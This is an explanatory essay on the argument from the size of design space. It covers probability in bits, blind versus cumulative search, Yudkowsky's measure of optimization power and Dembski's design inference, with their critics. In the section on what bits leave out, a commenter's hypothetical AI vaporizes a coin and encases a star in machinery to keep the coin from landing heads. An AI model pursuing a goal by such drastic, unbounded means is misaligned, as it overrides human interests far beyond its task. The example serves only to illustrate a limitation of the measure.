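# The argument from the size of design space, and its critics

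## Configuration spaces, targets and bits

The argument from the size of design space concerns the origin of things that work, such as cars, enzymes and computer programs. Each is one arrangement of its parts, and nearly every other arrangement does nothing useful. Writers have treated this imbalance as evidence about where working things come from. They disagree about what it is evidence of, and some critics doubt that it is evidence of much. The dispute spans evolutionary biology, the theory of search algorithms, the literature of intelligent design (the view that living things show the work of a designing mind) and the study of neural networks. It rests on a few ideas from probability that a deck of cards can illustrate.

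### Counting the orders of a deck

A configuration space is the set of all possible arrangements of a given set of parts. For a deck, it is the set of all orders in which the 52 cards can lie. Any of 52 cards may be on top, any of the remaining 51 may come second, and so on down, so the number of orders is

52! = 52 × 51 × 50 × … × 1 ≈ 8 × 10⁶⁷.

Configuration spaces get this large because choices multiply. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in twenty standard kinds, so there are 20¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹³⁰, possible proteins that are 100 amino acids long. A Toyota Corolla has very roughly 10²⁹ atoms, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, started from all the ways of arranging them.

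The target is the set of configurations that count as working, or as at least as good as the one observed. For a deck of cards, the target depends on what the player wants. One player may want a single exact order, such as spades, hearts, diamonds, clubs, each running from ace to king. Another may only want the cards grouped by suit, with the suits and the cards within them in any order.

Stating the size of a target requires a measure, which is a rule that assigns a size or probability to regions of the space. In a finite space the usual rule is to count configurations, giving each the same weight. In a continuous space an integral replaces the count. Equal weights are not always right, even for cards. A riffle shuffle cuts the deck in two and interleaves the halves, and a single riffle of a new deck can produce only 2⁵² − 52 different orders, about 4.5 × 10¹⁵. All other orders have probability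 zero. Trefethen and Trefethen calculated that some 0.06 bits of information about the starting order remain after about 1.5 × log₂ n riffles of n cards, which is eight or nine riffles for a full deck. Giving every order the same weight therefore assumes that someone has shuffled the deck thoroughly. The right weights are much less obvious for proteins and cars, and one objection to the argument starts from this difficulty.

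### Bits

The fractions are so small that a logarithmic scale is easier to work with. A target with probability p is worth log₂(1/p) bits. Alex Altair's *Draft: Introduction to optimization* explains that each bit halves the remaining probability. If someone ranks the states of a system from worst to best, a state in the middle has one bit and a state at the 75th percentile has two. Twenty bits is about one in a million, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576.

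Altair's example of three coin flips, ranked by the number of heads, shows what "at least as good" means in the calculation. One of the eight outcomes has three heads, so three heads are worth three bits. Two heads are worth only one bit, because four of the eight outcomes have two heads or more.

In the deck, one exact order has probability 1/52!, and log₂(8.07 × 10⁶⁷) is 225.6, or about 226 bits. For the target "each suit together, in any order", the four suits can follow one another in 4! = 24 ways, and the thirteen cards within each suit can lie in 13! = 6,227,020,800 ways. The number of orders in the target is

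4! × (13!)⁴ ≈ 3.6 × 10⁴⁰.

Of the 52! possible orders of a deck, 3.6 × 10⁴⁰ keep the suits together. That is only one order in 2.2 × 10²⁷, so specifying this target takes about 91 bits. Specifying one exact order among those 3.6 × 10⁴⁰ takes another 135 bits. Bits add when probabilities multiply, so specifying one exact order of the whole deck takes 91 + 135 = 226 bits.

Every thorough shuffle leaves the deck in an exact order that had a probability of 1 in 8 × 10⁶⁷. A 226-bit event therefore happens whenever anyone shuffles cards, and it is no reason for surprise. The improbability becomes interesting only if the target was chosen independently of the outcome, as when a player names the order before the shuffle.

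### How far blind search can reach

Blind search means drawing configurations at random, without using earlier results. For a target of probability p, the average wait is 1/p draws. The table gives the wait for some targets in the deck if a machine shuffles it thoroughly a billion times a second.

| Target | One order in | Bits | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ace on top | 13 | 3.7 | 13 nanoseconds |
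| The four aces on top, in any order | 270,725 | 18 | 0.27 milliseconds |
| All red cards together and all black cards together | 2.5 × 10¹⁴ | 48 | 2.9 days |
| Each suit together, in any order | 2.2 × 10²⁷ | 91 | 71 billion years |
| One exact order | 8 × 10⁶⁷ | 226 | 2.6 × 10⁵¹ years |

A faster machine would do better, so it is worth asking what the fastest conceivable one could do. The Planck time, about 5.4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, is the shortest interval to which present physics attaches a clear meaning. The universe is about 13.8 billion years old, or 4.35 × 10¹⁷ seconds. One draw per Planck time over that whole span makes

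(4.35 × 10¹⁷) / (5.4 × 10⁻⁴⁴) ≈ 8 × 10⁶⁰ draws,

and log₂ of that number is about 202. A target of 202 bits is therefore the smallest that such a search can expect to hit once; its chance of at least one hit is about 63 percent. Beyond that point every further bit roughly halves the chance. One exact order of the deck lies about 23 bits further out, and even this absurdly fast shuffler would have had one chance in ten million of finding it by now. Yudkowsky imagines the same rate of drawing for his car and concludes that many ages of the universe would pass before the atoms fell into so much as a wheeled wagon.

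The figure of 202 bits is for one stream of draws. A thousand parallel streams would add ten bits. If each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe were a separate shuffler, the limit would rise by 266 bits, to about 468. But the figure assumes one shuffle per Planck time, which no physical process achieves, and the table's billion-a-second machine reaches only 88 bits in the age of the universe. Recording failed orders to avoid repeating them saves only one bit. Rough estimates of time and speed suffice here because the limit depends on their logarithms, so an error of a factor of a million in either one moves it by just 20 bits.

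### Why sorting is easy

Yet anyone can put a deck in order within a few minutes. One efficient method is to split the deck into halves, sort each half by the same method, and merge the two sorted piles by repeatedly comparing their top cards and taking whichever belongs first. Merging n cards takes at most n − 1 comparisons, so the final merge, of two piles of 26, takes at most 51. The round that produces those piles takes at most 50, and the earlier rounds take at most 48, 44, 36 and 20, for a total of at most 249.

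Comparing cards differs from guessing in how much a player learns at each step. The first time a player compares two cards from a well-shuffled deck, either is equally likely to belong first. Either answer eliminates half of the 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orders, which is one bit of information. Later comparisons can yield less, since earlier ones may have made one answer more likely than the other, but a yes-or-no answer never yields more than one bit on average. No method of comparing pairs can guarantee a sorted deck in fewer than 226 comparisons, because 225 answers cannot distinguish among 52! orders. The merging method comes close to that minimum.

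A failed guess at the whole order, by contrast, eliminates only one of the 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orders, which gives the player about 1.8 × 10⁻⁶⁸ bits of information. The target is the same size whether the player guesses or compares, but only the player who compares gets usable information along the way.

### Cumulative selection

Sorting by merging is clever and had to be invented, but much cruder procedures also work if they keep partial successes. Suppose a player draws a card at random, keeps it if it is the next card in the order, and otherwise puts it back and draws again. The first card takes 52 draws on average, the second 51, and so on, so the whole deck takes an average of 52 + 51 + 50 + … + 1 = 1,378 draws. Blindly guessing the whole order takes an average of 52! attempts, which is the product of the same numbers.

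This is a simple case of cumulative selection: repeated variation in which improvements are kept and become the starting point for the next round. Kötzing (2024), in *Theory of Stochastic Drift*, analyses a version in which no card has to be finally right before it counts. The routine picks two positions at random, swaps the two cards if they are in the wrong relative order, and otherwise leaves them alone. The deck contains 52 × 51 / 2 = 1,326 pairs of cards, and after a thorough shuffle half of them, 663 on average, are in the wrong relative order. Each swap repairs at least one such pair on balance, so the deck never gets worse. Progress does slow down. With X wrong pairs left, the chance that the next try finds one is X/1,326, and the very last wrong pair alone takes 1,326 tries on average. A general theorem for processes that slow down in this way, which Kötzing credits to Doerr, Johannsen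 and Winzen (2010), puts the average total at no more than

1,326 × (1 + ln 663) ≈ 9,900 tries.

That is some forty times as many steps as merging needs. Beside 8 × 10⁶⁷ guesses it is nothing.

The feedback can be even vaguer. Doerr, Ghannane and Ibn Brahim (2022), in *Runtime Analysis for Permutation-based Evolutionary Algorithms*, describe a result that they credit to Scharnow, Tinnefeld and Wegener (2004). The procedure makes a few random swaps and keeps the new order unless it scores lower than the old one. The score is the number of cards in their right places, and it doesn't indicate which cards those are. A shuffled deck has on average only one card in its right place, and about 37 percent of the time it has none. Yet the number of steps grows only as n² log n, the same rate as for the routine that compares two cards before swapping them.

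In all of these cases the feedback comes from a person or program that already has the right order. Card arithmetic cannot show whether nature supplies comparable feedback or where it would come from, because those are empirical questions.

### Fitness landscapes

Whether cumulative selection reaches a target depends on how the partial successes are arranged. The standard way to picture this is a fitness landscape, which consists of a configuration space, a score for each configuration and a rule for which configurations are one step apart. Srivastava, Bank and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation*, trace the idea to the geneticist Sewall Wright, who in 1932 pictured a terrain of peaks and valleys in which height represented reproductive success. Their configurations are genetic sequences, and two sequences are one step apart if they differ at a single position.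 Researchers who study search algorithms use the same three components for other spaces, and *Visualizing Multimodality in Combinatorial Search Landscapes* (2025) includes permutations, such as the orderings of a deck of cards, among them.

Two orders of the deck are neighbours if swapping two cards turns one into the other. Every order then has 1,326 neighbours, and no order is more than 51 swaps from any other. So although the number of orders is immense, a short route to the target always exists. The difficulty is finding it without knowing which swaps lead towards the target.

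A good score makes that easy. If the score is the number of cards in the right place, swapping any misplaced card into its proper position always raises it, because the card it displaces was in the wrong place too. This landscape has one peak, and every climb can end there. Biologists call a landscape rugged when a change that helps in one setting does harm in another, or when there are several peaks. On a smooth landscape, as Srivastava and colleagues explain, a sequence that is d mutations short of the peak can reach it by d! direct routes, one for each order in which the mutations can occur. Ruggedness closes some of these routes, and a population may get stuck on a low peak.

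Doerr and colleagues deliberately designed a score that makes sorting a deck hard. It rises with the number of correct cards until only m are wrong, after which only the perfectly sorted deck scores higher. A search reaches that point quickly, but then has to move those m cards to their correct places in a single step. For a procedure that picks a few cards at random and permutes them, the expected time grows as nᵐ, where n is the number of cards. With 52 cards and m = 10, nᵐ is about 1.4 × 10¹⁷. An even harder score gives one to the sorted deck and zero to every other order. The procedure then has no partial successes to keep and can do no better than blind search. Each of these scores has the same target, a single order worth 226 bits.

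### The question

Suppose an object lies in a tiny target within a vast configuration space. If the measure was fair and the target amounts to far more bits than the available draws could cover, then blind search did not produce the object. Proponents and critics of the argument agree on little beyond that about how it came to be.

Yudkowsky's answer is an optimization process, meaning any process, with or without a mind, that reliably produces configurations high in some ordering. He uses the number of bits in the target as a measure of the process's power. Intelligent-design writers, notably William Dembski, infer a designer. Other critics reply that little follows from the target's size and that the evidence is in the object's structure. Still others ask by what measure the target is small, because the same object can fall in a large target or a tiny one depending on how someone describes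 the space and weights its parts.

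## The argument that a small target needs an optimization process

Yudkowsky wrote *Optimization* in September 2008 because he expected readers to ask what he meant by "intelligence". He started from the broader notion of optimization, which covers engineers, chess programs and natural selection, and explained it partly through an argument about where working things come from.

He opened the post with a remark by the biologist Richard Dawkins that no matter how many ways there are to be alive, there are "vastly more ways of being dead". As Dawkins concedes, living things differ enormously, and the arrangements of matter that would qualify as alive may be too many to count. But the argument depends only on their proportion among all possible arrangements, as it did for the deck sorted by suit.

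### The Corolla

Yudkowsky makes the same comparison for a Toyota Corolla. His first premise is that only an infinitesimal fraction of the ways to arrange the car's roughly 10²⁹ atoms make a car of any kind. His second is that an engineer could make an astronomical number of different working vehicles from those atoms, and most would serve a human driver less well than the Corolla does. If someone mixed up the air conditioner's parts in thousands of different ways, for example, nearly every result would be a recognizable car without a working air conditioner.

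Together these premises mean that arrangements at least as good as the Corolla make up a minute fraction of the space. The third premise is that random draws, even at one per Planck time, would not hit a target that small. Yet many Corollas exist, so something other than blind search makes them, which Yudkowsky calls an optimization process.

He gives no number of bits for the Corolla, and he says that nobody can measure optimization exactly outside small, formal domains. The argument doesn't need a number, because the target only has to be too small for blind search to find, and a few dozen parts are enough for that. Suppose a mechanic has sixty finished parts, each of which works in only one of sixty places. There are 60!, or about 8 × 10⁸¹, ways to arrange them, so finding the one that works takes 272 bits of optimization. Trying one random arrangement per Planck time since the beginning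 of the universe would provide only 202 bits. The example understates the difficulty of building a real car, which has thousands of parts that also have to be made.

Blind search may be enough to assemble the air conditioner by itself. If its parts could be assembled in 4,000 ways and only one of them cooled the cabin, selecting the right one would take about 12 bits of information. A mechanic who tried one random assembly an hour would find it in about two years of working days, on average.

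This does not make the Corolla an especially good car. Yudkowsky makes the same argument about the Hillman Minx, an old British family car, and points out that nobody gets even a wooden wagon by sawing boards into random shapes and nailing them together according to coin flips. He calls the Corolla "optimized" because nearly everything else in the design space is worse, but not "optimal", because a tiny fraction of the space consists of vehicles that are faster, safer and more economical.

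### The measure

Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), published the following month, turns this into a calculation. It takes two inputs: a ranking of the possible outcomes, which belongs to the process under study, and a measure on the space. The calculation adds up the size of every outcome ranked at least as high as the one achieved, divides by the size of the whole space, and converts the resulting fraction to bits:

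optimization power of x = log₂( size of the whole space / size of all outcomes ranked at least as high as x )

One commenter on the post gave the example of a puzzle with eight possible positions. Six are equally bad, one is better and one is the solution. If a robot leaves the puzzle in the second-best position, two of the eight positions are at least that good, so its score is log₂(8/2) = 2 bits. Solving the puzzle scores log₂(8/1) = 3 bits, and leaving it in any of the six bad positions scores log₂(8/8) = 0 bits.

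Low scores are weak evidence of an optimization process, because chance alone can produce them. If someone ranks eight outcomes without ties and draws one blindly, the average score is about 1.1 bits, and in very large spaces the average approaches 1.44. High scores are stronger evidence, because a blind draw has at most a 1 in 2ᵇ chance of scoring b bits or more. Yudkowsky thinks most optimization processes hit targets far smaller than one in a trillion, which is only about 40 bits. For example, a trillion random reorderings of the letters in a book would not produce a play as good as Shakespeare's.

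Because the score is logarithmic, an outcome can also be far from the best and still score highly. Doubling the number of outcomes that are at least as good lowers the score by only one bit. If a million possible designs outranked the Corolla, it would score only about 20 bits less than the best of them.

Scores for separate tasks add up. If the robot gets the puzzle three times, leaves it in the second-best state twice and solves it once, it scores 2, 2 and 3 bits, or 7 in total. The commenter found it strange that a machine should become more powerful whenever someone hands it the puzzle again. They proposed calling the score on a given occasion the "pressure" the machine exerted, and keeping "power" for the average score expected from it. Yudkowsky's text does not make this distinction. For a Corolla, the formula gives the pressure that went into one result. Estimating what its makers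 could do in general would require more results.

### What the bits leave out

The formula uses only a ranking of outcomes, so it doesn't measure how much better one outcome is than another. Yudkowsky imagines a switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed, when nobody knows which way it is set. Forcing it into the right position counts as one bit of optimization, the same as getting a coin to land on the side one wants. Another commenter imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin should not come up heads on its next flip. The AI vaporizes the coin, then builds a shell of machinery around a star to power an endless check that the coin is gone. It has still exerted about one bit of optimization. When the results of a choice are uncertain, Yudkowsky says, judging a mind's wisdom requires a utility function, which gives each outcome a number instead of just a rank.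 One then asks how many possible plans have an expected utility at least as high as that of the chosen plan.

The measure also has no term for time, number of tries, computing power or the layout of the space. Commenters pointed this out at once. Tim Tyler objected that exhaustive search would usually rank as the best method, and the AI researcher Shane Legg wrote that some tiny targets in enormous spaces are trivially easy to find.

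Yudkowsky had left these things out on purpose, because how hard a problem feels depends on who is solving it, and he wanted a quantity that did not. His example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. After one large effort, its programmers could win as many games as they liked by pressing a button. If human effort were the standard, every game after the first would count for almost nothing, although the machine had to find good moves in each of them. People also give little credit to solutions that seem obvious to them, even ones that a chimpanzee would never find. Yudkowsky thinks a theory of what impresses people has to include a great deal about people, and should start from something simpler, such as the improbability of doing equally well at random.

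### Power and intelligence

Yudkowsky therefore defines intelligence separately, as efficient optimization across many domains. Optimization power is the ability to shape the world, and intelligence is how well something uses its time, computing resources, senses and limbs to do so. A commenter on *Optimization* complained that by this standard a man who loses his limbs immediately becomes much less intelligent. Yudkowsky replied that the man becomes less powerful, and that if he can still shape the world as he wishes without limbs, he must be very intelligent.

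A system can also have more optimization power without being more intelligent. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He can now bring about outcomes that Einstein could not, though he is no cleverer than before. Yudkowsky's own example is a program that plays provably perfect checkers from the opening position. He calls it the most powerful possible optimizer for that game, though not necessarily the most efficient.

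The requirement of working across many domains excludes narrow specialists. A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but neither can do the other's work, while a person can learn from watching both. Natural selection works across many domains, since it can act on anything that affects reproduction, but it takes an enormous amount of time and an enormous number of lives. Yudkowsky calls evolution stupid by human standards, even though no engineer can yet build a butterfly.

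Others have proposed similar definitions. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, another October 2008 post, Yudkowsky quotes the AI researchers Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, who defined intelligence as the power to quickly find an adequate solution in what looks beforehand like an immense search space. Muehlhauser (2013), in *What is Intelligence?*, adopted "optimization power divided by resources used" as a working definition but admitted that it was still imprecise. The economist Robin Hanson thought it was a mistake to divide by resources, since memory, time and money are not interchangeable units of one resource. He wanted to ask how output changes with each kind of input.

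A participant in the discussion *How to measure optimisation power* argued that the original measure already implicitly includes the resources a process uses. This has some merit, because a machine that spends all its time calculating will not change much else. But the measure gives the same number of bits to two processes that reach the same outcome, even if one took a billion years longer.

In the argument from size, the smallness of a target is evidence of how powerful the process that hit it was, not of whether that process was quick, efficient or conscious. A slow, wasteful process without a mind can score as highly on this measure as a team of engineers.

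### The rabbit in the box

Yudkowsky reports that when he presents this argument to a popular audience, someone usually says that creationists argue the same thing, that a working rabbit would be astonishingly unlikely to fall out of a shaken box of atoms. He agrees that it would be, but thinks the creationists' mistake is to leave out natural selection, which he describes as "the non-chance retention of chance mutations". Mutations occur at random, but whether they persist depends on how they affect their carriers, and over a few billion years the useful ones accumulate into a rabbit.

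Natural selection counts as an optimization process under his definition, so the rabbit is no exception to his argument. He and the creationists agree about the box of atoms but disagree about which other processes could have produced the rabbit.

Yudkowsky had met the same reaction a year earlier when he described evolution as slow, random and unable to plan. His listeners wondered whether he was conceding that nobody could assemble a watch by shaking its parts in a box. *The Wonder of Evolution* (2007) answers that evolution builds complex machinery in small steps, or by adapting older machinery to a new use, rather than by shaking parts in a box. For example, flying squirrels, which can glide, evolved from squirrels that jumped between treetops with some help from the shape of their bodies.

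The post sketches how parts come to depend on one another. Gene A is simple and slightly useful by itself, so it spreads until the whole population carries it. Gene B is useful only with A, but by then A is everywhere, so B spreads too. Next comes A*, a modified A that depends on B, then C, which depends on A* and B, and then B*, which depends on A* and C. Removing any one piece now breaks the machine, even though it began with a single gene and every change was an improvement when it arrived.

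If, for illustration, each of these five changes were a one-in-a-million mutation, getting all five together would be a 100-bit event and would take about 10³⁰ tries. If they came one after another and the population kept each one, they would take about five million tries, not counting the time each needs to spread. This works only if every change is useful when it comes. Whether real organisms evolved through such a sequence is a question for biologists, and Yudkowsky's sketch shows only that the final interdependence does not rule one out.

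Yudkowsky spends most of the post warning against giving evolution too much credit. He complains that some people treat praising evolution as a way of siding with science, and end up insisting that a whirlwind really can assemble a Boeing 747, which is the creationists' caricature. Evolution cannot plan simultaneous changes. If an improvement needs two one-in-a-million mutations at once, and neither is useful alone, selection doesn't help until both have appeared, so the population has to hit a 40-bit target by blind search. Yudkowsky finds it remarkable that such a process works at all, and thinks admirers who call it a wonderful designer miss this.

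He also says that selection cannot explain the first replicator, because selection needs something that already copies itself. He calls the first replicator a pure accident. It may have been a strand of RNA, a relative of DNA that can both store information and drive chemical reactions, and it probably copied itself very badly. He grants that it was very unlikely to appear on any one occasion, but it had to appear only once, and there were many tide pools where it could happen. By the reasoning he applies to the Corolla, the first replicator must have been a large enough target for blind search to hit, but he doesn't estimate how large that target was.

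### From bits to belief

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky says the number of bits measures how surprised an observer should be by an outcome if no optimization process is present. He concludes that highly optimized outcomes are strong evidence that an optimization process produced them.

A commenter replied that this looked like the fallacy behind p-values. A p-value is the probability that chance alone would give a result at least as extreme as the observed one. It is a tail probability, so called because it covers everything from the observed result to the far end of the distribution. Yudkowsky's measure is the logarithm of just such a probability. But to decide between two hypotheses, an observer has to compare how probable each of them makes the result that actually occurred:

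odds after the result = odds before × (probability of the result with an optimizer / probability of the result by chance)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which can differ greatly from a tail probability, as the commenter's example shows. Suppose that any optimizer, if there is one, would exert at least 100 bits, and that the outcome scores 10. The likelihood ratio is zero, because an optimizer would never have stopped at 10 bits. The observer should conclude that chance produced a slightly lucky result, even though chance gives an outcome at least that good only once in 1,024 tries.

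A "10-bit result" here means an outcome worth at least 10 bits but less than 11. Chance produces an outcome worth 10 bits or more once in 1,024 tries, and half of those outcomes are worth 11 bits or more, so a 10-bit result occurs by chance once in 2,048 tries.

| What the observer learns | What an optimizer would do | Probability by chance | Probability with an optimizer | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
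| At least 10 bits | Always exert 100 bits or more | 1/1,024 | 1 | 1,024 to 1 for an optimizer |
| Between 10 and 11 bits | Always exert 100 bits or more | 1/2,048 | 0 | Optimizer ruled out |
| Between 10 and 11 bits | Fall short of 100 bits once in a million | 1/2,048 | At most 1/1,000,000 | At least 488 to 1 against |
| Between 10 and 11 bits | Land in any of 226 one-bit bands with equal probability | 1/2,048 | 1/226 | 9 to 1 for an optimizer |

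The tail probability is correct in the first row, for someone who knows only that the outcome met a 10-bit threshold. Anyone who sees the outcome itself has more information and has to use it.

The commenter also suggested the repair that appears in the last row. Yudkowsky's conclusion holds if an optimizer is as likely to exert any one number of bits as any other, but then he ought to state the assumption. With 226 bands, about as many as a deck of cards allows, a result of b bits has a likelihood ratio of 2ᵇ⁺¹/226. Results below about 7 bits count against an optimizer, and a 91-bit result, such as a deck with its suits together, favours one by about 2 × 10²⁵ to 1. More generally, if q is the probability that an optimizer would land in the observed band, then

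evidence for an optimizer, in bits = b + 1 − log₂(1/q).

Yudkowsky's claim therefore holds for really small targets unless q is astronomically small. Even a very vague guess about the optimizer weakens the evidence only slightly. If each of the Corolla's atoms had two possible positions, scores could reach 10²⁹ bits, and spreading an optimizer's chances evenly over that range would reduce the evidence for an optimizer by only 96 bits. The objection is strongest for modest scores, or where someone has good reason to think that the optimizer would have done much better.

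The calculation also assumes that the observer knows what the optimizer wants, a difficulty Yudkowsky raises himself. Thirty coin flips produce a jumbled string of heads and tails. If a mind wanted exactly that string, it hit a 30-bit target. But if the observer considers all 2³⁰ strings equally likely to be the one the mind wanted, the probability of the observed string is 1 in 2³⁰ with or without the mind. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the string is no evidence of a mind. Hanson made a similar point in the comments on *Optimization*, arguing that without some limit on the possible preferences, one can explain any behaviour as the optimization of something.

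Yudkowsky answers that some of the evidence is needed to justify the assumption that an optimizer exists, some to justify the guess about its goals and some to justify the guess about its power. The hypothesis is worth having only if it then predicts more than the evidence needed to justify it. For the Corolla, little evidence is needed, because everyone knew beforehand that people want to get from place to place. He also thinks partial knowledge can be enough. A traveller who found alien machinery wired with flexible superconducting cables could recognize an excellent way of carrying current without knowing what the current was for.

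Even with the goal fixed, something other than fair chance or an optimizer can produce the result. If a coin comes up heads thirty times in a row, a mind that wanted heads would explain it perfectly, but so would a coin with heads on both sides. Yudkowsky sees no need to say that such a coin "wants" to come up heads. He says talk of optimization becomes useful when people cannot predict the steps of a process but can still predict its narrow end point, even after they disturb it. For example, a spectator can be confident that Deep Blue will beat an amateur without foreseeing a single move. To predict where billiard balls will stop, by contrast, the spectator would have to follow every collision.

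A bad choice of measure can likewise give bits of optimization where there was none. If all 52! orders of a deck count equally, the orders that a single riffle of a new deck can produce form a target of about 174 bits, and every such riffle hits it without anyone steering the cards. Yudkowsky says that the measure should describe the probabilities without optimization. For the atoms in a car or a cell, working out those probabilities requires a good deal of physics and chemistry, which counting arrangements can't replace.

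If the measure is suitable and the goal is fixed in advance, a very large number of bits is strong evidence against chance, but it does not favour one optimization process over another. Natural selection and a designer could both produce a rabbit, so the likelihood ratio between them depends on what sort of rabbit each would be expected to make, and the improbability of getting one by chance cancels out. An argument for a designer, such as Dembski's, therefore needs a further reason to exclude selection.

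## The argument that a small target needs a designer

In the early 1980s the astronomer Fred Hoyle compared the chance that life arose at random to the chance that a tornado in a junkyard would assemble a Boeing 747. Creationists took up the comparison, and so did Richard Dawkins, one of their best-known opponents. In *The Blind Watchmaker* he likened throwing scrap metal together until it makes a 747 to spinning the dial of a bank safe until it opens. Every setting of the lock is equally improbable, but only one opens the safe, and that setting is fixed before anyone touches the dial.

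Gregory Dawes (2007), in *What is Wrong with Intelligent Design?*, points out that both sides therefore agree that living things have a quality that one can specify in advance and that random assembly would almost never produce. They disagree about what explains it. William Dembski, a mathematician and philosopher, has made the most detailed case for a designer.

### Dembski's inference

Dembski set out his method in *The Design Inference* (1998), applied it to evolution in *No Free Lunch* (2002), and revised it with Winston Ewert for the 2023 second edition of the first book. The method works by elimination. If a law of nature made an event likely, as gravity makes a dropped stone likely to fall, the observer attributes the event to that law. Otherwise the observer attributes it to chance, unless it is extremely improbable and also fits an independently given pattern. Such an event has what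 Dembski calls specified complexity, and he concludes that a designer was responsible.

"Complexity" in this phrase means improbability. In *Another Way to Detect Design*, Dembski illustrates the two conditions with strings of letters. A long random string is complex but fits no pattern, the word "the" fits a pattern but could easily turn up by chance, and a Shakespeare sonnet is both complex and specified.

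Dembski puts the threshold for rejecting chance at 1 in 10¹⁵⁰, or about 500 bits. He gets this figure by multiplying the 10⁸⁰ elementary particles in the universe by 10⁴⁵ changes a second, a limit based on the Planck time, and then by 10²⁵ seconds. Similar reasoning gave 468 bits for a universe in which every atom shuffles cards once per Planck time. Dembski's figure is about 30 bits higher because he allows the universe a billion times its present age.

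Requiring an independent pattern excludes targets that someone draws after the event. An archer who shoots at a blank wall and then paints a bull's-eye around each arrow has shown no skill. Dembski's favourite real case is Nicholas Caputo, a Democratic official who drew lots to decide which party came first on the ballot paper, and drew his own party 40 times out of 41. Dembski counts all the sequences with at least 40 Democrats. There are 42 among the 2⁴¹ equally likely sequences, so the probability is about 1 in 50 billion.

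This is the "at least as good" calculation that Yudkowsky uses, and it gives almost 36 bits. That is far short of 500, so concluding that Caputo cheated requires a lower threshold specific to the case. Richard Wein (2002), in *Not a Free Lunch But a Box of Chocolates*, a critique of Dembski's second book, calls the procedure for setting that threshold highly arbitrary. The radio signal in the film *Contact* passes the 500-bit threshold. Its 1,126 beats and pauses spell out the prime numbers from 2 to 101, which makes 1,126 bits if beats and pauses are equally likely.

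### The 2023 version

A weakness of the early method was that people with enough background knowledge can find a pattern in almost anything. Dembski gave the example of an astronomer who recognizes a constellation in stones scattered on a road. Dawes wonders whether a likeness of Elvis would also count.

The later version makes the observer pay for the pattern. Dembski, in *Specified Complexity Made Simple*, defines a specification as a pattern with a short description and measures both the description and the improbability in bits:

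specified complexity = log₂(1/p) − length of the description

His example is a party of ten people. Any given list of ten birthdays has a probability of about 1 in 4 × 10²⁵, or 85 bits, and most lists take many words to describe. If all ten guests were born on New Year's Day, the list is just as improbable but takes only a few words to describe, and nobody would attribute it to chance.

The subtraction is mathematically sound. There are at most 2ᵏ descriptions of k bits, so if each picks out an outcome of probability p, the chance of hitting any of those outcomes is at most 2ᵏ × p. Suppose 60 bits are enough to describe a deck sorted by suit and rank. The exact order is worth 226 bits, which leaves 166 after subtraction, so a thorough shuffle has at most one chance in 2¹⁶⁶ of producing an order that any 60-bit description picks out. An observer, like the archer, can therefore choose the pattern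 after the event and still make a fair test. But p is always a probability under a particular hypothesis about how the event came about, so a high score counts only against that hypothesis.

### How Dembski excludes selection

Dembski uses "chance" for every process that involves no design, including natural selection, so he has to show that selection could not have produced the object. In *No Free Lunch* he tries to show this for the flagellum of the bacterium *E. coli*, a whip-like tail that a molecular motor turns.

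Dembski bases the first half of this argument on an idea from the biochemist Michael Behe, who calls a system irreducibly complex if it stops working when any of its parts is missing. Behe often compares such a system to a mousetrap. The flagellum needs about thirty proteins for its motor and about twenty more to help assemble it. Dembski argues that if a partial flagellum does nothing, selection cannot build the flagellum gradually, so the whole thing must appear at once.

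He then calculates the probability that it would. One factor is the chance of collecting the right proteins. He assumes that the flagellum needs 250 protein molecules, five copies each of 50 kinds, that ten different proteins would do for each kind, and that the cell draws at random from its 4,289. Each draw then succeeds with probability 500/4,289, and all 250 succeed with probability (500/4,289)²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻²³³, which is 775 bits. He includes two more factors, one for the proteins forming in the first place and one for their falling into the right arrangement, and puts each below his threshold as well.

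The second edition challenges defenders of selection more directly, as the evolutionary biologist Joe Felsenstein recounts in *Dembski and Ewert wish upon a star* (Panda's Thumb, 2024). Dembski and Ewert say biologists are the ones arguing from ignorance, because they appeal to cumulative selection but almost never name the actual series of mutations. They cite Behe's view that major innovations need several mutations together, each harmful alone. They also doubt that small steps connect every living form to every other. In English, for example, many words cannot be reached from others by changing one letter at a time.

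Yudkowsky makes the same point about simultaneous mutations, but how often evolution has needed them is an empirical question. The calculation for the flagellum assumes that evolution needed one enormous change. Wein thinks Behe's argument cannot justify that assumption, because parts can change their function. A fish's fin may be useful for swimming and for clambering over rocks long before any animal walks on it. Likewise, a protein that contributes nothing to a half-built flagellum may have been useful elsewhere in the cell, and two working subsystems can combine in one step. The figure of 10⁻²³³, which Wein calls another tornado in a junkyard, leaves out these possibilities, so it is the probability of an event that no biologist believes happened.

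### Two meanings of "improbable"

Wein's main criticism is that Dembski uses "improbable" in two senses and needs both at once.

The flagellum is surely improbable if every arrangement of its parts is equally likely, but so are many things that nobody designed. Johannes Kepler thought the Moon's craters were too round to be accidental and concluded that the Moon's inhabitants had dug them. Surfaces with such neat circles are a tiny fraction of all possible lunar surfaces, yet falling rocks made the craters.

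Selection can also produce things that are improbable in this sense. Wein's example is a program by Kumar Chellapilla and David Fogel that bred neural networks to play checkers. It began with 15 networks with random parameters. In each generation, every network produced one altered copy, all 30 played a tournament, and the 15 with the highest scores survived. The program reliably produced very good players, although random parameters would almost never make one. Dembski accepted that the players had specified complexity but replied that Chellapilla and Fogel had put it there themselves by keeping the criterion for winning constant. Wein finds it absurd that such a simple choice, the obvious one for anyone who wants a checkers player, could contain hundreds of bits.

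Felsenstein gives a numerical example in *Dembski and Ewert dump functional information* (Panda's Thumb, 2024). There are 4¹⁰⁰⁰ possible DNA sequences 1,000 letters long. If 4⁶⁰⁰ of them are at least as fit as the one a biologist observes, the observed sequence scores log₂(4⁴⁰⁰) = 800 bits, well above Dembski's threshold. But selection could reach that score by establishing a favourable letter at 400 sites, one site at a time, with each adding two bits. Felsenstein says the 800 bits are not evidence of a designer unless someone shows that this cannot happen. He does not claim that the steps are available in every real case, and the bit count alone cannot establish whether they are.

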